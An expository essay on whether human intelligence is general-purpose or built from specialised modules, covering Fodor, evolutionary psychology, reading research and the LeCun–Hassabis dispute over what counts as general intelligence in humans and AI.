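# Are humans general-purpose agents or composites of specialised programs, and how should general AI agents be judged?

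## What it means to call a mind general-purpose or composite

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes human intelligence as general because it lets people cook, read, argue and do mathematics, and defines AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Both definitions use people as the standard, so it matters whether people are general, and in what way.

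Researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is general. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison that cannot define generality. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues instead that general cognitive capacities let people settle deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, all very unlike the African savannah where the species evolved. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two positions. They treat people as the model of general intelligence but describe human cognition as a collection of many distinct abilities, and they score AI systems separately on ten of them.

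On the general-purpose view, human competence comes mainly from a few mechanisms that work on any subject matter, while on the composite view it comes mainly from many specialised programs working together, each a mental mechanism that handles one kind of problem or information. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find a related split among AI researchers, who seldom state which side they take. When larger models improve on many tasks at once, researchers who think of intelligence as a single capacity see progress towards it, while those who think of it as many capacities see separate gains.

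### Three senses of "general"

A person can be general in that they can already do many things. An educated adult can plan a journey, walk over rough ground and follow an argument. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish this from the claim that people can learn almost anything, including medicine, plumbing or chess. These abilities don't always occur together. A newborn baby can learn a great deal despite being able to do very little, and an office software package may have thousands of functions without being able to learn.

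Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general in either sense. An ordinary adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom they take as the peak of human learning in chess, plays far worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. In their view, people adapt very well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, and poorly outside it. Chess shows that human learning has a ceiling, but it is an awkward example of a narrow range, because people did not evolve to play chess and yet a great many learn to play it tolerably well.

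Another sense of "general" comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has unlimited time and memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had this sense in mind when he replied to Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, that brains are extremely general. A person with enough time and paper could work through any computer program by hand, but so could a very simple machine with enough time and memory, and being general in this sense doesn't determine what a person can do in a lifetime.

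Whether a mind is general in any of these senses does not determine how it is organised. A mind with thousands of specialised programs might do and learn many things, while a mind with one all-purpose learning mechanism might achieve little if that mechanism were slow.

An agent, in the ordinary sense, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that AI research has no standard definition. OpenAI emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Supporters of enactivism, who understand cognition as the activity of a self-maintaining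 being, require more than this. By the ordinary definition, a chess program is an agent with a single goal in a single setting. Calling an agent *general* adds a claim about how many goals and settings it can handle.

### Architecture and origin

Cognitive scientists describe the mechanisms that make up a mind's architecture in terms of domains (subject matters or kinds of information). Samuels (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Modularity*, illustrates this with the old theory of mental faculties. Philosophers traditionally conceived of judgment as a domain-general faculty, which does the same job whether the topic is politics, geology or music. At the end of the eighteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall proposed separate, domain-specific faculties for music and mathematics.

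The claim that the mind is divided by subject must mean more than that we can sort human abilities by subject. *Innateness and Domain Specificity* (Khalidi, 2001) treats a skill as domain-specific if it does not easily extend to other subjects. One of its examples is the vervet monkey, as the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth described it. Within their own group, the monkeys behave as if they understood cause and effect, reciprocity, and that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. They do not readily show comparable behaviour with other species or inanimate objects, even where it would be useful.

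Specialised knowledge differs from a specialised mechanism. Someone who knows both botany and law may be applying one way of reasoning to two bodies of fact. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, called this kind of picture the "Library Model", in which a small number of general devices draw on a library of specialised material. It counts as a general-purpose view however large the library is.

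Whether the parts come from genes, individual learning or culture is a separate question. Khalidi calls a capacity innate to the extent that it would develop even from a meagre stimulus. Such a capacity can be fully general. People might, for instance, be born with a disposition to draw certain kinds of inference about any subject. People can also learn domain-specific skills. Khalidi suspects that psychologists join the questions of innateness and specialisation because it is easier to find out whether a specialised capacity is innate than whether a general one is.

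Reading is a specialised skill that nobody is born with. As Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it*, writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for a brain system dedicated to written words to have evolved. Yet people who can read, in whatever script, have a small region in the left visual cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) tracked how this area developed in ten six-year-olds, who were scanned six or seven times from the end of kindergarten onwards while they looked at words and other images, such as tools, faces and houses. Responses specific to words emerged in the first months of school, as reading speed rose sharply. The same patches of cortex had earlier shown a weak preference for tools, and they kept it while gaining a stronger response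 to words.

Following ten children through a school year cannot show whether the lessons caused the change or it came with age. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, therefore ran a randomised trial, which assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. Before the lessons, the future word area responded about equally to words, faces and cars. Afterwards, the two groups differed in how strongly it responded to words relative to cars, so the teaching had changed its tuning. However, most of the difference came from a fall in the response to words in the spoken-language group, and the children who had learned letters did not yet show a significant preference for words.

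Injury can also take reading away while sparing related skills. In the 1890s the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described a patient who could read only letter by letter but could still write normally. *The reading brain*, a review that recounts this case, also explains why the word area is not purely a product of learning. Connections between regions for vision, speech sounds and meaning exist before a child learns to read, and experience with text then tunes the tissue where they meet. Chauhan, McCook and White (2024) point out in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* that the region's preference for words is not absolute and shifts with the task a person is doing. Reading still shows that a specialised ability need not be innate.

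### Modules

Much of the literature calls specialised programs modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the term its technical meaning in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, where he listed nine typical features of modules. The explanations below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

| Feature | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow class of inputs | Recognising faces |
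| Mandatory operation | The right input sets it going, whatever the person wants | An English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central accessibility | The person cannot report its intermediate steps | A listener is aware of what a sentence means, but not of how the brain analysed its sounds |
| Speed | It finishes within about half a second | People can repeat speech aloud with a lag of about a quarter of a second |
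| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use what the person knows elsewhere | Two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after one has measured them |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and not theoretical | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | A visual area for colour |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can disable it and spare the rest | Loss of face recognition alone |
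| Characteristic development | It appears on a regular schedule | First words at about twelve months |

For Fodor, a system counts as a module if it has most of the features to an interesting extent, and encapsulation matters most. He thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning was not. Anything people know may be relevant when they decide what to believe (in his example, botany can constrain astronomy), and an encapsulated system could not draw on all of it. He therefore saw the mind as a mixture of specialised systems for perception and language and general ones for reasoning.

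Later authors loosened the concept of a module in different ways. Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, kept domain specificity as the only defining feature and left the rest, including innateness, to be settled case by case. Peter Carruthers defends massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists largely of modules, even in its reasoning, but he conceded that this would not be remotely plausible if "module" meant what Fodor meant by it. He gave up encapsulation and eventually domain specificity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this left two properties, that a module can be damaged separately and that other systems cannot access its inner workings. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by its functional specialisation, meaning the job for which natural selection shaped it. They expect modules to be domain-specific,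 but they define domains by the form of the information rather than its subject matter.

Barrett and Kurzban have a good reason for widening the definition of a module. A system can be slow, or open to outside information, and still be specialised, but critics had often argued as if it could not. The wider definition also makes massive modularity much easier to accept, however. Barrett and Kurzban extend it even to working memory, which holds whatever information people are using, from a telephone number to a chess position. A mind could thus consist entirely of modules in this sense and still owe much of its competence to parts that work on any subject. For the dispute about generality, it is more useful to ask how domain-specific the mechanisms are than whether they count as modules.

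### From behaviourism to the present dispute

Faculty psychology lost its standing in the nineteenth century, partly, as Samuels recounts, because of its association with phrenology, Gall's theory that the shape of the skull reveals character. Behaviourism dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Its leading figures explained behaviour by learned associations rather than faculties, and supposed that much the same laws of learning held for every subject matter and for rats as well as people. From the late 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children come to know more about grammar than the speech around them could teach, and he credited them with an innate faculty specific to language. He thought that vision and number also had their own principles. Fodor's book of 1983 confined modules to perception, language and the control of movement. By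 1992 the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby were extending them to reasoning, and they later wrote of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers in the mind. Cecilia Heyes also accepts specialised mechanisms, but holds that cultural learning builds many of them, and calls these cognitive gadgets. AI researchers are continuing this debate when they disagree over whether people are a fit standard for AGI.

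### Observations that would favour each view

Both views can explain the breadth of what people do, but they predict different patterns of success and failure. If people rely mainly on a few general mechanisms, practice on one task should improve performance on very different tasks, which psychologists call far transfer. People should find a problem about equally hard whether it concerns numbers, other people or machines, provided they know enough about each. Injury to a central mechanism should weaken many abilities together. If people rely mainly on specialised programs, practice should help mainly with the task practised and similar ones. Two problems with the same logical structure should differ sharply in difficulty when their content differs, and injury should sometimes remove one ability without affecting others.

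Finding out where the parts came from requires different evidence. An ability that appears in every culture, and early in infants with little relevant experience, is a better candidate for an innate program than one like reading, which people lack unless they are taught. But neither early appearance nor universality would show that the ability is specialised, since a general capacity to learn could have both.

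A chess master who plays bridge badly may have a mechanism that works only for chess, or may not know much about bridge. Under the Library Model, we would expect the same failure even from a person whose reasoning is entirely general. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to make sure that people have the knowledge they need in both subjects before comparing how well they use it.

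## Evolutionary arguments for many specialised programs

Evolutionary psychologists have made the best-known theoretical case for the composite view. They treat the mind as a product of natural selection and ask what kind of mind could have solved the problems that human ancestors faced. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, and Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, concluded that it must have contained a great many specialised programs. Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, agreed, and added an argument from the way bodies evolve. Their combined case has three premises:

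1. Different adaptive problems need different solutions, so a set of specialised programs will outperform one mechanism that has to handle everything.
2. A mechanism without built-in content (information or procedures for a particular kind of problem) faces far more possibilities than it could ever examine.
3. Complex organisms evolve by adding separable parts, each with its own job.

The conclusion is massive modularity, in the looser sense of "module" that requires only functional specialisation.

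### Different problems, different solutions

Cosmides and Tooby define an adaptive problem as one that recurred during evolution and whose solution promoted reproduction. They argue that a mechanism that handles two such problems has to compromise between them. Vervet monkeys, for instance, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because each predator requires a different response. A monkey should climb a tree to avoid a leopard, but stand up and search the grass for a snake. If there were only one call, listeners would not know which response to make. The monkeys therefore need several responses, although one mechanism that sorts predators into kinds could produce them all.

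Choosing food and choosing a mate provide a stronger example. Suppose a person learns, by a single rule, to prefer whatever has been around since childhood and has done no harm. The rule works well for food, because a plant the family has eaten for years is probably safe, while an unfamiliar berry may be poisonous. But applied to sexual partners, it favours brothers and sisters, and the children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease. Reversing the rule would prevent incest but make the person prefer unfamiliar food. Tooby and Cosmides therefore argue that people have a separate mechanism for the sexual case, which treats having lived together in childhood as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual interest.

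A general learner might try to discover the exception from experience, but it would first need some way to recognise a mistake. Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single standard for recognising mistakes would work. Having sex with a sibling is a mistake, but so is refusing to help one. A learner that concluded "avoid siblings" from the first mistake would then make the second.

This is a good argument for separate standards of success, but a weaker one for separate ways of thinking. People might be born with specialised motivations, such as a dislike of bitter tastes and a lack of sexual interest in childhood companions, and still rely mostly on one general mechanism to work out how to get food and find a partner.

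The premise also doesn't settle how finely to divide the problems. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* points out that researchers can't properly investigate whether evolved systems are domain-specific until they define a domain. Choosing food, for example, could be one problem or a dozen. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, treat avoiding toxins in early pregnancy as a distinct problem, because some toxins that an adult can tolerate may harm an embryo. But the solution they describe is a temporary change in the sensitivity of the ordinary food-aversion system rather than a new program.

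### The combinatorial explosion

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate their second premise with a calculation. Someone who can do only one of 100 things each minute has 100 × 100, or 10,000, possible sequences of behaviour over two minutes. Over an hour, the number is a 1 followed by 120 zeros. Most of these sequences would be useless or fatal, and no brain could compare them all. A child who hears a new word faces the same difficulty, because indefinitely many meanings would fit what the child can see.

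Specialisation helps because problems in a narrow class have more in common, which allows shortcuts. A frog can catch insects with a simple detector in its retina because insects resemble one another in ways that objects in general do not. Fewer shortcuts work as the class widens. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a perfectly general system could rely only on what is true of every situation, which is almost nothing.

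Some of the necessary information may also be unavailable to any individual. Cosmides and Tooby use the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. Selection favours helping when

C < r × B,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both in terms of reproduction, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 2 units and bring him 3. Selection favours refusing, because 2 is more than half of 3. But it also favours a brother who urges her to help, since he discounts her cost by half, and a mother who does the same, since she is equally related to both children and 3 is more than 2. Nothing that the woman can observe reveals the rule, and her family has an interest in teaching her a different one. Natural selection can "find" it because, over thousands of generations, people whose behaviour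 fitted the rule left more descendants.

These arguments are hard to answer if the mind is assumed to have no built-in content, but they are weaker against more moderate versions of the general-purpose view. Combinatorial explosion defeats a system that examines every option, but a general learner can imitate other people, try small variations on what worked before, and stop when a result is good enough. It can also use knowledge it has already acquired, as in the Library Model. Tooby and Cosmides allow that knowledge, as well as procedures, can guide a search. A culture can also accumulate knowledge that no one person could discover in a lifetime, at least where relatives have no reason to mislead one another.

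Chess is also a problem for the argument. It has an enormous number of possible move sequences, and evolution cannot have provided a program for it, yet ordinary players choose sensible moves in a few minutes. Cosmides and Tooby reply that people perform poorly and unevenly on such tasks, using an assortment of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. But people can still escape a combinatorial explosion without built-in content for the particular problem, whether they use a general learning mechanism or a combination of older programs.

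### Evolution by separable parts

Carruthers argues that evolution typically adds new special-purpose structures to the ones an organism already has. No animal has a single organ that sees, hears and smells, or one that does the work of both heart and liver. He thinks we should expect the mind to follow the same pattern, with separate mechanisms for estimating number, predicting collisions and understanding other people.

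The comparison with organs does not show that the mind's parts divide by subject matter. The heart has one job but supports running, digestion and thought, and memory could likewise be a distinct part of the mind that serves every subject. *Evo Devo meets the mind*, which applies ideas from evolutionary developmental biology to psychology, distinguishes developmental, functional and mental modules. Evidence that bodies grow from semi-independent units is therefore not by itself evidence that reasoning about people and about objects uses different programs.

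Carruthers expects many modules to share components, and he allows that different modules might use the same learning procedure. The system that learns vocabulary and the one that extracts the shapes of objects from vision could both use Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Carruthers would still count them as separate modules, because they take different inputs and produce different outputs. But a supporter of the general-purpose view could accept this arrangement too, since it is close to the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that much of the brain learns in the same way and that its parts differ mainly in what they learn from.

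### Fodor's objections

Fodor argued against massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), partly by questioning how each module gets the right input. Barrett and Kurzban recount his example of a mind with one module for triangles and another for squares. Something must tell the shapes apart before sending each to its module. Because it has to accept both shapes, it is less specialised than the modules it serves. If more specialised devices did the sorting, something would still have to sort their inputs.

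Barrett and Kurzban reply with a model from *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (Barrett, 2005). The enzymes in a cell share a common pool of molecules, and each enzyme binds only to molecules that fit it, without a central device to deliver them. Modules could similarly pick out their own inputs from a common pool of information.

This answers the claim that a sorting device is logically necessary. However, it requires information to arrive in a form that the right module can recognise. A loan and a gift may look identical, and people often need to know local customs or the history between the people involved to tell them apart. A module for detecting cheats could not respond to an unpaid loan until some other process had identified it as a loan, and that process might need knowledge about almost anything.

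Fodor's other objection extends his earlier point, that anything people know may be relevant, to everyday inference. Someone wondering why a friend is late might think of a rail strike, the friend's sick father, or the clocks having gone forward. Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, describes the central problem of Fodor's book as a tension between the local nature of computation and the global nature of some thinking. A program works on the symbols it is currently processing, but the relevance of a belief can depend on everything else a person believes. Fodor concluded that no computational system could explain this kind of inference, so his objection applies to general-purpose programs too.

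Carruthers reverses this reasoning. He argues that if the mind is computational, and a process that consults all of a person's beliefs would take impossibly long, then the mind must consist largely of processes that consult only a few. He distinguishes what a module accepts as input from what it looks up while working. His example is a simple module for deciding what to do. It takes the strongest current desire, searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get that", and checks whether the action is possible here and now. If it isn't, the module looks for a way to make it possible, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Such a module could accept a belief about any subject but could perform only a few simple operations on it.

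Carruthers admits that human practical reasoning differs from this, because people combine ideas from different subjects and reason about them in many ways. He proposes that the language faculty, itself a module, joins the outputs of other modules into sentences, which the mind can then use in further reasoning. He acknowledges that hard problems remain, including how people form wholly new thoughts, such as that of a red dragon on the roof dreaming of diamonds.

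In *So how does the mind work?*, Pinker (2005) objects that Fodor modelled everyday inference on the scientific community, which has had millennia to connect distant facts, while common sense accomplishes much less. Barrett and Kurzban add that a specialised system can have wide access to information, as an internet search engine does.

Together, these replies show how a mechanism might retrieve a relevant belief without checking every belief. But a mechanism that retrieves beliefs about trains, illness and clocks with equal ease is general in the sense at issue. Barrett and Kurzban avoid this conclusion only because they define domains by form, which makes even the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" domain-specific. That rule applies equally well to botany and law, which is all the general-purpose view requires.

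### Changing environments

The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argue, by contrast, that evolution in changing environments favours general mechanisms, because a program tuned to old conditions may be useless in new ones. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to make a similar argument. General intelligence is an advantage where conditions change quickly, social competition is strong and resources are unpredictable. In stable surroundings it wastes energy, as the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest.

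Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection cannot prepare a species for problems it has not met. This is true of any particular new problem, but if our ancestors repeatedly faced unfamiliar animals, climates and neighbours, then coping with the unfamiliar was itself a recurrent problem, and selection could have favoured mechanisms for it. Evidence about the past is needed to determine how often conditions changed and whether specialised programs could have kept up.

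Tooby and Cosmides have a better reply. A lump of clay can take any shape, but an animal that could behave in any way at all would soon die. Useful flexibility requires a goal and a way to work out which behaviour will achieve it, so a general mechanism would still need guidance from more specialised ones. This is compatible with Chiappe and MacDonald's argument, which gives a reason for general mechanisms to evolve but doesn't imply that specialised ones would disappear.

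### What the arguments can establish without data

The evolutionary arguments make it very unlikely that the human mind starts with no goals, no biases about what to learn, and no information about the world. Few present-day supporters of the general-purpose view need to claim that it does. On the other side, Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be domain-general, provided that specialised ones surround them. Ermer and colleagues think the mind probably contains several domain-general programs, but they reject the idea that a general system with a few added constraints would be enough. The two sides still disagree about how much of human competence each kind of mechanism explains, which calculations about ancestral problems cannot measure.

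Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the debate over massive modularity is ill-posed because its participants confuse levels of analysis. For example, we can describe a person as unable to help seeing an illusion, or we can describe the mechanisms that produce the experience. "Automatic" makes sense only in the first description, which includes a person who might have wanted to see something else. In the second, every mechanism simply does what it does, so asking whether some of them are under the person's control mixes the two levels.

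Their criticism leaves open how wide a range of subjects each mechanism handles, a question we can ask entirely at the level of mechanisms. To answer it, psychologists have to compare how people perform when the subject changes, as Cosmides did in her card-selection experiments. Carruthers likewise describes his case as broadly empirical and expects scientists, not philosophers, to settle it. Evolutionary arguments can suggest where to look for specialised programs, but several different architectures could produce the same adaptive behaviour.

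### Tooby on machine intelligence

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied the argument to AI. His "iron law" is that a program which makes a system intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He inferred that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not appear just because computers become large enough. In his view, engineers should instead combine many "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant within one domain and useless outside it. They would then have to work out when to activate each program, how to translate information between programs, and which should take priority when they conflict. Tooby had experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff, when he was afraid of falling but needed to keep climbing to reach safety. The problem of when to activate each program is close to Fodor's input problem. Tooby held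 that evolution had solved it by selecting bundles of programs for how well they controlled behaviour together.

Large language models have since made the iron law harder to defend. A single network, trained mainly to predict text and then trained further, can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. Scale has brought much more breadth than Tooby expected. The older argument that a problem-solver needs content from somewhere has held up better. In 1992, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that a programmer could supply an AI system with this content, whereas organisms had to get it from natural selection. Language models get much of theirs from human writing, which contains what people have learned about many subjects. Their success shows that one training procedure can absorb such content, but not that a model could succeed without it. It also does not show whether the trained network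 uses shared or specialised mechanisms for different subjects.

Tooby also argued that natural intelligence evolved to control action, while the AI systems of 2015 were at most trivially motivated and could take only a narrow range of actions, such as running a refinery or switching a furnace on and off. AI agents can now act in far more ways, by writing and running programs and using other software. This does not show that they have motivations in anything like Tooby's sense, because he thought an animal's motivations were tied to a comprehensive picture of the world.

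## Mathematical arguments about generality

AI researchers have also argued, sometimes mathematically, about whether any mind could be general, regardless of how humans evolved. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, started a public dispute in *EP20* (2025), a 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "general intelligence" is just a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion".

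Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues describe universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis did not claim that people have this ability, and he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he still considered brains "extremely general".

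### LeCun's count

LeCun offered a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" of his view in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off at a given moment, the brain receives a million yes-or-no inputs. Recognising a pattern, such as a face, then means answering "yes" to some combinations of inputs and "no" to the rest. A rule of this kind is called a Boolean function.

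Three binary inputs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. A function can give either of two answers for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. In general, n inputs allow 2^(2^n) functions, so a million inputs allow 2^(2^1,000,000). The exponent, 2^1,000,000, has more than 300,000 digits.

A brain can compute very few of these functions. Suppose it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each stores 32 bits. The brain then holds 3.2 × 10^15 bits and can encode at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions. This exponent has only 16 digits. LeCun concluded that people are ridiculously specialised.

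The count refutes the claim that people could learn to recognise every possible pattern, but no finite system could do that. A system needs 2^n bits to store an arbitrary function of n inputs, one bit for each answer. On the estimate above, a brain could store such a function for up to 51 inputs. A computer with a billion times as much memory could manage 81, which is still far short of a million. The count therefore can't show that people are narrower than some other system that we might call general.

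Almost all of the missing functions are also patternless, meaning that nobody could describe them much more briefly than by listing every answer. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than its full list of answers. Nobody could realistically learn the patternless functions from examples, because the answers for some images don't help predict the others, and a person who saw ten new images a second for eighty years would see only about 25 billion.

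The functions that people need are very different from patternless ones. Researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab propose that the meaningful functions in nature, including those involved in vision, language and movement, consist of a small number of reusable parts. A fair test of human generality would ask how many functions of this sort people can learn. LeCun and his co-authors reply that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. That worry is reasonable, but a few examples of regularities that people miss and other systems detect would support it better than the enormous number of patternless functions does. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals use to find their way by sound, and statistical inference with very many variables.

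### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which they credit to David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). In the version about learning, if all possible functions are equally likely, every learning method has the same average accuracy on cases outside its training data.

The 256 yes-or-no functions of three binary inputs illustrate why. Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight input combinations, and the answer was "yes" each time. Only two of the 256 functions fit these observations, and they differ only in their answer for the eighth combination. If both functions are equally likely, a learner that predicts another "yes" has the same chance of being right as one that predicts "no".

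In the real world, though, they aren't equally likely. Neighbouring points in an image usually belong to the same object, and a plant that was safe to eat last week is usually safe today. A learner that expects such regularities to continue will do much better than one that expects them to break. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about how broad a successful learner can be in a world with structure.

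The mathematical result does support a point that Tooby and Cosmides made on evolutionary grounds, that a learner with no assumptions cannot learn. But these assumptions need not be about a particular subject. A preference for simple patterns, for example, can help in learning both botany and law.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task receives almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This is a separate argument, because the theorem does not involve energy or any other limited resource. It also works only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI system on several tasks can help performance when the tasks share structure and can harm it when they compete for the system's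 capacity. Experiments on the transfer of skill are needed to find out how much human tasks have in common.

Their favourite example is a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry. They expect it to fold proteins less well than a specialist would, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. They may be right, but the example is about how skilled a system can become at one task. A system that came second to a specialist at every task would still be able to do a very wide range of tasks.

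### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of universal intelligence in 2007 that does not treat all environments alike. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.
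- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each additional bit of complexity.

An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Doing well in the simpler environment therefore adds about a thousand times as much to the score. Because the weights are unequal, the no free lunch theorem does not apply, and some agents score higher than others.

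The formula defines "general" precisely, without reference to people, whom Legg and Hutter considered "far too limited" to be the standard. But it is hard to use. No program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but that can be enough to change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter wrote that they would have to overcome practical challenges before they could turn the measure into an effective test.

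Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. But the formula sets no minimum score, so one agent can score higher than another without doing well everywhere, just as one person can be fitter than another without excelling at every sport.

The choice of weights is a greater difficulty for comparisons with people. Simulating a village, including its language and family quarrels, would take an extremely long program, so the village would have a tiny weight, far smaller than that of a small abstract puzzle. The abilities people use most could therefore add very little to their score, and a low score would not show that they lack breadth in the world they live in.

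### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis argued for a more modest standard, under which a system is general if its architecture can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He also argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

Being able to run any program is an easy standard to meet. The lecture *Turing Complete*, from Middlesex University, explains that a system needs only a finite-state machine, which switches between a fixed number of states according to simple rules, and an infinite tape to write on. In theory, one can therefore build any computer program out of neurons, although Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines.

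A person working through a program by hand at one step per second would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps per second does in one second. Finding the right program is harder still. There are about 10^30 programs 100 bits long, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and most useful programs are far longer. A learner has to narrow the search with assumptions or previous knowledge, which Turing's result does not supply.

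No program can learn literally "anything computable", even with unlimited time and memory. For any program that predicts the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every item wrong. Such sequences are as contrived as the patternless functions in LeCun's count, so they matter little in practice, but they show that general learning, like general recognition, can only be general over a limited range.

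Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis mainly by arguing that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They add a result about planning problems, in which a planner must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal by changing yes-or-no facts about the world. Fifty such facts allow about 10^15 situations, and in the worst case finding a plan quickly becomes unmanageable. An agent can avoid this by restricting the environments and goals it deals with.

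They acknowledge that worst-case results do not make planning impossible in practice. Someone planning a journey can divide the trip into stages and plan each in turn, and the same shortcut works for building a house.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Both sides use chess as evidence. LeCun says "we suck" at chess because people cannot search through positions as quickly as computers or remember as many. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, each with about 35 possible replies, so a player who examined every possibility three moves ahead for each side would have to consider nearly two billion positions.

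Hassabis replied that Magnus Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, so we shouldn't expect perfect play. Hassabis was impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's examples bear more directly on generality than LeCun's, because they concern the range of human skill rather than its limit. But thousands of engineers built the 747 using knowledge accumulated by many societies, so it is better evidence of what cultures can do than of what one person's mind contains. People also tend to invent games that people can enjoy and machines that people can build, so a list of human inventions would look broad to us even if there were whole classes of invention that no human could conceive.

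LeCun also appeals to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find intellectually demanding, such as calculus, are often easy for computers, while tasks people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for them. LeCun said in December 2025 that robots still could not do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues explain the paradox by evolution, arguing that the abilities that come most easily to people are the ones that mattered most for survival, whether or not they are simple.

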